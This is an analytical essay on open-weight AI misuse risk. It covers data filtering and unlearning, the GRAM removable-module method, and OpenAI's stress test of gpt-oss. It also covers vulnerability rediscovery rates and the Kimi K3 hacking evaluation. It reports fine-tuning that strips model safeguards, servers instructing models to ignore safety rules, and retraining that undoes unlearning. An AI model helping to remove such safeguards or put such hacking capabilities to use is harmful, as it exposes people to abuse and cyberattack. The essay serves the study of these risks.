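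At the end of August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without publicly explaining why. Other users had copies, and an unaffiliated group soon uploaded one to the same site. Many holders used the model to make lawful pictures and had built tools around it. The contents of its training data did not make those pictures worse, so these holders had little to gain by switching. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, had much more sexual material filtered from its training data, but version 1.5 remained the most popular model for explicit images, according to Thiel's report.

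People who wanted to make abuse images had strong reason to keep the flawed model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims include real children whose photographs offenders alter.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, recorded 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so newer video generators probably account for much of this increase. The count also depends on where the charity's analysts look. But the rise came after LAION had cleaned its dataset and Runway had withdrawn the model, and neither step could affect other models or the copies that offenders already had.

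The law also makes this flaw unusually hard for outsiders to investigate, because a successful test and the evidence attached to a report may both be illegal. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. Their own form directs people to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let approved organisations test models for this ability without breaking the law, which could help developers fix a model before release.

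For language models, people have gone beyond keeping an old version. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 Ollama servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The count includes only servers whose instructions were visible from outside.

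## Whether a capability can be taken out of a model or kept out of it

Updating a published model does little to stop attackers who can keep the old copy. It would help more if developers could keep dangerous capabilities out of the models they publish. Zingg and colleagues found no reliable way to patch a finished model, but since 2025 researchers have made real progress, mostly by changing what a model learns in the first place.

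### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The usual safeguard is to train the model afterwards on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on text about a dangerous subject and is designed to leave it unchanged on other text. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to guess almost at random about the subject.

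With data filtering, the developer removes documents about the subject before pre-training, so the model never learns from them.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and many other papers report that modest further training removes refusals and restores much of the knowledge that unlearning seems to erase. The inventors of unlearning methods often claim much greater resistance to this retraining than independent testers later find. Casper and colleagues leave open whether this is a fundamental limit on changing a finished model or nobody has yet found the right method. They suggest that unlearning might work better if developers ran it for much longer or during pre-training.

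### Filtering a subject out of the training data

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who proposed a reporting system for dangerous capabilities.) Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed mainly in whether the researchers had first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

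Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and let through the roughly 92 per cent that contained too few of them. The second used a small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, to classify the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, 8.4 per cent of the pre-training documents. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the main model.

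To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that overlaps with weapons knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the guessable ones and added a harder format that did not show the model all the answers together. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. They showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

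The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

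Filtering did not help when the user supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when an attacker could both retrain the model and supply the text. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. However, experts are better than novices at finding and using such papers, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model without the background knowledge is at a similar disadvantage.

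These results show only that filtering makes misuse more difficult. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which many people could afford. Suitable training text might be harder to get, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. The models were also weak for their size, and gpt-oss-120b has about seventeen times as many parameters.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. Models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

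The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical licensing and entrance exams, but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a developer can use both safeguards.

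Combining filtering with other training may protect a model better than filtering alone. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also trained the model against the subject at intervals throughout pre-training. Their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model protected only by filtering did. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly aims to prepare a model before release so that it resists learning a forbidden subject later.

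### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do as well as possible in hacking competitions.

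The biology version beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one of four in-house tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, it and o3 both failed every exercise on a simulated computer network.

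In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI based its case for release on two questions. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

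OpenAI did not give the rival models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, and so probably underestimated them. This made the comparison harsh on gpt-oss, but it may also have been too reassuring. The researchers had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Wallace and colleagues share a worry raised in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases from successive releases can add up.

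The hacking results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI judged every model it had tested to be well below its High level for cybersecurity, but eleven months later its own models broke into Hugging Face.

The study also has a discouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had filtered harmful material from the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology, so the halving had made no substantial difference. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove every relevant document, because a fact that appears in ten papers will probably still appear in some of them after half are gone. A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data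 is therefore informative only if the developer also reports how much it removed and tests the result.

### Training a subject into a removable part

Filtering leaves the developer with one model that is ignorant of the subject, which is no use to vaccine researchers. The obvious remedy is to train a second model on the full data, but that roughly doubles the cost. AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a cheaper alternative, gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which they described in July 2026. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a plain account of the method. For virology, it works like this:

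1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. Each sensitive subject gets its own module.
2. When the model trains on general text, its main weights learn as usual. The developer sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main weights and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the developer freezes the main weights some of the time, about half in the largest test on several subjects. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up in the module.
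4. After training, the developer deletes the module from any copy that should not have the capability.

A developer could then publish a copy without the module and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured success by comparing the new model with an ordinary model trained on everything. The new model's "compute ratio" for virology is the fraction of its training steps that the ordinary model needed to predict virology text as well as the new model does. A ratio of 1 means the new model is missing none of the ordinary model's knowledge of virology, and a low ratio means it is missing most of it.

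They first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted into 48 topics. With the relevant module deleted, the model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with an average of 0.95 on the topics the researchers kept. A separate model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65, so GRAM worked about as well as filtering. Filtering still left the score at about two-thirds of the average for kept topics, presumably because stories about deadlines use much the same language as the others.

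The next test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering and did little harm to general performance. One training run covered all 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would have needed a separate run for each. When the researchers trained the models on a little of the missing material, the effect of GRAM lasted about as well as that of filtering, while most of the effect of MaxEnt disappeared.

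GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. Its average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated the unlabelled virology papers as general text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be a big practical advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes.

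The attack in this test used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect more training to restore some of the capability. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective with size when each model was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, which is what would matter to an attacker. The researchers also don't know what happens when a developer turns such a model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure that it will, although Amodei called this research promising for open-weight models in his July post.

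GRAM also requires the developer to choose the sensitive subjects before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to choose them later, for models built from many specialised parts known as experts. The developer adds new experts to a finished model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and deletes those experts before release. If this proves reliable, a developer that finds a problem late will not have to train the model again from scratch.

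### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

The experiments with the clearest results removed factual knowledge of biology or medicine. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works well there because such facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. Details of how a certain virus spreads, for example, appear almost only in virology papers. By contrast, filtering has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive language, which needs no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues say very narrow scientific topics have also been difficult, and they think filtering works best on a whole field.

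Hacking is different because it relies on skills that programmers use every day. Programmers and attackers both have to understand a flaw like Heartbleed, whether to prevent it or to exploit it. Even if a developer removed every article about attacks from the training data, a model that can read code, work out what it does and test it would still have most of the skills needed for hacking. Removing those abilities too would ruin the model for programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for AI.

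OpenAI's worst-case study supports this view. When the hacking version of gpt-oss failed, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Extra training on hacking hardly helped, but a model that is better at long tasks of any kind should also be better at breaking into computers. Developers are working hard to improve those general abilities.

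GRAM's cybersecurity module leaves open whether a cybersecurity capability can be taken out of a model or kept out of it. The researchers trained the module on academic security papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, while the main weights still learned from ordinary code. They did not test whether the model could still find a vulnerability in a program.

According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, while training it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged those capabilities similar to those of the previous version, Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall. Anthropic may have held hacking skill steady while other skills improved, which would be a modest success, but outsiders cannot tell how well the model would have hacked without the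 attempt.

Even in biology, the gap may not last. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge. Nobody has shown this for weapons knowledge in a filtered model. But AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a model might also be able to reconstruct what its developer left out. Laboratory facts are harder to deduce than theorems because many come only from experiments. Casper and colleagues list the emergence of dangerous capabilities from harmless data as an open problem.

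### What a later discovery can still change

"No fix exists" is therefore too strong a claim about models in general. Developers can keep some subjects out of a model well enough to make misuse considerably harder, but they have to apply these methods before release. If outside testers discover that an open-weight model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, the developer can filter the relevant papers out of the training data for its next model, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

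Even this limited benefit depends on developers using the methods. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what attackers could do by modifying its model. Some developers may have done more than they reported. But they have little commercial reason to do this work, because a safeguard against misuse by strangers does not make a model more attractive to customers.

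If a developer lets a limited group of outside researchers test a model before publishing the weights, the developer can still change the model everyone receives in response to what they find. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release, but none of the ten reports mentioned it.

Some people reply that old copies will soon stop mattering because better models will replace them. According to one version of this argument, which AE Studio reported in its newsletter, an American developer should build the world's most capable open-weight model, remove its dangerous capabilities before release and so "make Beijing's giveaways second-best". Most users would then choose the safer model because it was better, and no one would have to persuade them to install a safety update.

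This is a good strategy for honest users, although the software projects on GitHub that kept their old models for years suggest that many would be slow to switch. It is much less effective against attackers. To someone who wants help with a virus, an older model that can provide it is more useful than a newer one that cannot. Attackers would abandon the old model only for one that was better at causing harm. If another developer releases one, the old copies lose their importance, but attackers then have a more dangerous model.

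Old models can also improve, because people can fine-tune them on better data, connect them to better tools or give them more time to work on a problem. Casper and colleagues note that such changes can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. A developer that judged a model safe in 2025 could only use the methods available then, so its judgment may not hold as methods improve.

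How quickly an old capability loses its value depends on what it is used to attack. A model that finds vulnerabilities becomes less useful once defenders use a better one to find and patch the same vulnerabilities, at least on computers whose owners install the patches. In biology, a method for making a virus more dangerous still works after a better model appears. Amodei expects defences against such a virus to take years to put in place even in the best case, and a copy of a model that could help someone make one would stay dangerous for at least that long.

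## Whether published findings help attackers more than defenders

Publishing that a model has a dangerous capability does little harm if attackers already know about it. If they don't, and nobody can change their copies of the model, the news may help them for years. The harm therefore depends largely on counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. For software, researchers have estimated this by counting how often two parties find the same vulnerability.

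### How often two parties find the same vulnerability

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied 207 vulnerabilities that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The group kept them secret and wrote programs to exploit most of them, much as an intelligence agency might. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) reports that in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities the group was holding. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the 14 years. The average vulnerability stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years.

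Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of repeat discovery in a different kind of record. They studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all serious, that had been reported to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7 per cent had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, but in OpenSSL only two of 57 vulnerabilities were repeat discoveries. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

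The two studies differ partly because they looked at different vulnerabilities. RAND's group wanted ones it could use to get into other people's computers, and its skilled staff may have found some that few others could. Bug reports include more that are easy to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for bug hunters, fit this explanation. People reported vulnerabilities in its most severe class more than once 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next class down.

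The two studies also counted different events. RAND recorded a match only when somebody else made the vulnerability public, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues recorded a match when two people reported the same vulnerability to the software's maker. They could detect matches only until the patch came out, because hardly anyone reports a vulnerability after that. Both methods probably undercount. RAND's sample was also small, with usable dates for only about 127 vulnerabilities. Neither study measured how often the second finder was a criminal, which is the figure that matters most here.

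Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, had already asked what such rates imply. In Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a researcher who has just discovered a vulnerability can disclose it or say nothing. Disclosure leads to attacks on people who have not yet patched, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which happens with probability *p*. That attacker's circle then exploits it privately, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until the secret gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

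*p* (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

With *p* at 12.7 per cent, private attacks would have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones to justify disclosure. Rescorla thought they usually do less, since fewer people know about the vulnerability and heavy use soon exposes it. The model is even biased towards disclosure in one respect, because it counts every second finder as an attacker.

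Finding vulnerabilities might still be worthwhile if it left fewer of them and made software safer. Rescorla tested this with a public database and could not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate. He concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into automatic patching and recovery from attacks. He also admitted that the data were poor. Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, got more favourable results in his doctoral research on the operating system OpenBSD. The rate of discovery did fall over time, and he found strong anecdotal evidence that people working separately discover the same vulnerabilities.

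### Repeated discovery since AI joined the search

Maintainers now see far more duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment that Willison reposted in April 2026 that the kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. He said that most were correct, and that every day two different people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, wrote that separate groups were reporting the same problem within the few days it took to merge a fix. In a reply to a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

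In May the kernel project began requiring people to report bugs found with AI publicly instead of through the private list, according to Tom's Hardware. Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", Slashdot reported. According to the new documentation, several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. The reasoning is that an attacker could have found such a bug too, so secrecy mostly delays the fix.

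At Samba's rate of one in three, private attacks would need to do only twice as much damage as public ones for disclosure to be the better choice under Rescorla's inequality. But Bagnall points out that models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, which increases the damage from going public before people have patched. AI therefore affects both sides of the inequality.

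Duplicates are also much rarer in some software. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), seven models searched 12 parts of Windows without hints. Together they found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 16 of these were found by more than one model. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model reported such a flaw, another model had already looked at the function containing it and reported nothing there.

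The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how often the models find vulnerabilities that others also find. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in those parts of Windows between January and September 2026, and the seven models together found 58 of them, or about a quarter. That is a higher rate than Herr and colleagues found for any product, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models had large budgets and worked on a version that predated all the fixes.

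A vulnerability is much easier to find again once someone has said where to look. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with AI. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and the best open-weight one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62. All the authors work for or with AISLE, and the vulnerabilities were already public, so some models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The models also did much worse on code written in C, the language of OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a similar test on six vulnerabilities linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none.

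Anthropic's own disclosures show the drawback of waiting to report vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found through Project Glasswing. Maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had found more than 26,000 possible vulnerabilities but had entered only about a tenth in the ledger, because people had to check each one first.

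So far there is little sign that attackers have gained more from AI-found vulnerabilities than from others. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities (CyberScoop, 2026). The case for telling software maintainers quickly is therefore stronger than it was when Rescorla wrote, but it depends on their being able to write a patch.

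### Attack tools that anyone can download

A dangerous capability is more like a published attack tool than a vulnerability, which a patch removes. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made attacks that companies use to test their own defences. It works as its makers intended, it is equally effective for attackers and security testers, and nobody can recall copies of it.

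Tools let less skilled people act on what experts know. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues that found relatively few break-ins while only a description of a vulnerability was public. The number rose dramatically once somebody released a program that carried out the attack.

However, attackers do not adopt every published tool. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security firm Intezer traced the use of 129 open-source attack tools by criminal gangs and government hackers. These groups widely adopted tools for controlling a victim's computer remotely and for hiding code in its memory. They seldom used tools that required a deeper understanding of the technique, even when the tools were clearly useful for attacks. Litvak suggested that researchers who publish attack tools could deliberately make them harder to use.

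Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks, shows that restricting sales does not keep a tool from criminals once copies leak. The security firm Proofpoint saw attackers' use of it rise by 161 per cent between 2019 and 2020, much of it with pirated copies. But defenders could study the same copies. In 2022 Google published rules for detecting 34 pirated versions, and the next year Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft in getting a US court order against servers that ran them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen online had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, though it has an interest in reporting a fall, and some attackers had moved to other tools.

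The recovery was possible because a hacked computer running Cobalt Strike has to contact a server that the attacker controls. Defenders can search the internet for those servers and recognise the traffic. An open-weight model on an attacker's own machine contacts no server, so defenders cannot detect it this way. They may recognise the attacks it produces, but those vary between runs and need not carry any mark of the model. Defenders can still learn from having the model themselves, above all by running it against their own systems before an attacker does, which is what Metasploit was for.

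### What a tester can reveal about a model

A tester might publish the fact that a model has a dangerous capability, a measurement of that capability, or a method for eliciting it. These differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

The fact that a model has a dangerous capability is usually the part of a published finding that helps attackers least. Anyone who has the model can ask it to write an attack and see what happens, and developers advertise how well their models program. The fact can help attackers more when few people have thought to look, as with the gap in DNA screening that Microsoft's researchers kept secret until the patches were ready.

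Measurements can be hard for an attacker to reproduce, since a careful test can take many runs and a specially built network. With a published ranking, an attacker can choose which model to download without testing them all. But those models are already available, and the attacker could make a passable guess from the developers' own benchmark results. Defenders get more from a measurement, because they can use it to judge how soon they need to act and against which threats.

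A published method usually adds most to what readers can do, because the same model can perform very differently depending on how people use it. In the Windows experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 bugs when it had a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into a readable form. When the researchers removed the disassembler's server, it found 23. Longer runs also helped, though far more with Sol than with xAI's Grok 4.7. With the disassembler and a larger budget, Sol found 51 bugs in the first third of its budget and 43 in the last third, while Grok found 18 and then one.

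Simecek and colleagues also found that technique could make up for a weaker model. Running a model four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more of the 95 vulnerabilities. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66, whereas four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128. An attacker who reads this learns how to find more vulnerabilities for less money, and so does a maintainer with no budget. As with Browne's attack programs, the main beneficiaries are people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can follow a published method but could not have devised it.

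Prompting techniques matter less as models become easier to use. The security firm Forescout tested models in 2026 and found that the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complicated prompts. Half of the models it tested developed exploits successfully, whereas 93 per cent had failed a year earlier. If a plain request is enough, testers have no technique to withhold, and an attacker needs only the model.

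Testers have the most reason to withhold a method when it takes considerable skill to devise and the people it threatens cannot quickly fix the problem. Methods for finding software bugs seldom meet the second condition, because maintainers can use them too. A method for getting a model to give instructions for making a virus might meet both.

### Kimi K3, before and after release

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For a few days, the public could read independent test results while only Moonshot had the weights.

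The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' figures with some more detailed ones from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

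| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten tries | 1 | not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at these tasks in June. The institutes concluded from K3's one complete attack that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier to attack than a real network in some respects, because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and its builders had made sure a route existed.

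K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models also attempted it, but only because the institutes had arranged for the models' safeguards to be switched off. An ordinary criminal would face those safeguards on the American models and practically none on K3, so the gap in the table overstates the American models' advantage as tools for crime.

On 23 July Moonshot could still have responded to the findings by postponing the release of the weights, training the model to refuse such work, or putting a filter on its online service. Once the weights were out, users could have fine-tuned away any refusals, and there was no time to train a new model on filtered data. Postponing the release was the one step that would have kept K3 out of attackers' hands, and it required only a decision. The institutes' assessment, last updated on 12 August, mentions no change to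 the model.

The assessment gave attackers little they could use immediately. The institutes published no prompts or attack code, and anyone with an account had already had a week to try K3 and see that it didn't refuse. Attackers could learn from the scores that K3 would soon be the best open-weight model for their purposes, which was perhaps useful.

After the release, Moonshot could apply the findings only to its own service and to later models. Companies could still learn from them what sort of network K3 could break into, and the absence of defenders in the simulation suggests that monitoring would have made the attack harder. The findings became more useful to attackers, because they now described a file that attackers could download and keep. According to The Decoder, the British institute warned that open models' growing skill at hacking creates "a persistent and irreversible risk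 of misuse".

Forescout's work on Kimi K2.5 shows how testing can still help at that stage. Moonshot had already published K2.5's weights, so Forescout could do nothing about the model. But during its tests, which also used other models and its own software, Forescout found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Its staff had missed one of them when they examined the program by hand. These are ordinary vulnerabilities that OpenNDS's developers can patch. Forescout also found that inexperienced attackers could now use such models, but that finding didn't identify anything to patch.

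### The marginal-risk argument then and now

Defenders of open weights could reply that K3 changed little, since better models already existed. The Brown University students made this marginal-risk argument about GPT-2, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set it out carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify a specific threat, then establish what risk and defences exist without open models. Only then can they show how much risk open models add, how easily people could defend against it, and how uncertain the answer is.

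The marginal risk framework improved on the debate of the time. Many people who warned about models had shown that a model could produce harmful information, but had not checked whether a search engine offered the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They did regard sexual images of real people made without consent as a case where open models had plainly added harm.

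In July 2024, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future either. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. That position was reasonable given what models could do in 2024.

Two years later, the framework is still useful, but its early results for hacking are out of date. An open-weight model has completed a simulated attack on a company network. In the Windows experiment, the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 bugs each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 for $208 in computing, or $11 a bug, compared with $175 for Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 found 15, and 11 still worked against the version of Windows released nine months later. A search engine cannot do this, and older bug-hunting programs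 need an expert to set them up.

How much K3 added depends on the baseline. Compared with GLM-5.2, it scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network. Compared with the best closed models, it added no new ability, but no developer could refuse a request or close an account. A criminal already using GLM-5.2 gained a little, while one who couldn't get past closed models' refusals gained much more. An assessment that reports only one comparison can make the release look trivial or alarming.

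VulnCheck's finding that attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-found vulnerabilities than others supports those who expected the added harm to be small. However, the data cover only the months before K3, and they show which vulnerabilities attackers used but do not record which model helped them. If a criminal used K3 to exploit an old, well-known vulnerability, it would not be counted as AI misuse.

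### Why testing is worth more before release

If a test reveals a dangerous capability before release, the developer can remove it or withhold the weights, so attackers never get a copy that has it. If the capability were discovered after release, attackers in the earlier example of 100,000 downloaded copies would still have all 1,000 of theirs.

Testing a model before release also eases the conflict over publication. A tester who finds a reliable way to draw out a dangerous capability can give the developer every detail, and keeping the method secret doesn't harm users because they don't have the model yet. The developer can also warn defenders first. After release, the tester has to choose between publishing a method that helps attackers and withholding it from researchers who need it to check the result.

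Testing before release involves fewer people, and they may have poor access to the model. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone. They tested the model as Moonshot served it, whereas an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune it. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous came closer to what an attacker would do, but its own staff did the work. Outsiders could do the same only if a developer gave them the weights in confidence.

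People will also keep finding capabilities that early testers missed. ExploitBench measured whether K3 could exploit known vulnerabilities. Months later, Kim and colleagues showed that K3 could find new ones in Windows. Their work can help Microsoft and the developers of the next models, but it came too late to affect what attackers had downloaded in the summer.

An early test is more useful than a late one only if the developer is willing and able to act on the results. Moonshot had only four days to do so. Developers who want time to retrain a model need to give outside testers access months before the planned release date, and to decide in advance which results would make them withhold the weights.

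## Whether defences can be repaired before attackers have the capability

When testers find that a closed model has become good at hacking, they can also roughly estimate when attackers will be able to download a similar one, because open-weight models have so far matched the best closed models within months. Maintainers of the likely targets can use that time to repair them. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast open models catch up and how fast repairs happen, and there are now figures for both.

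### How far open models are behind

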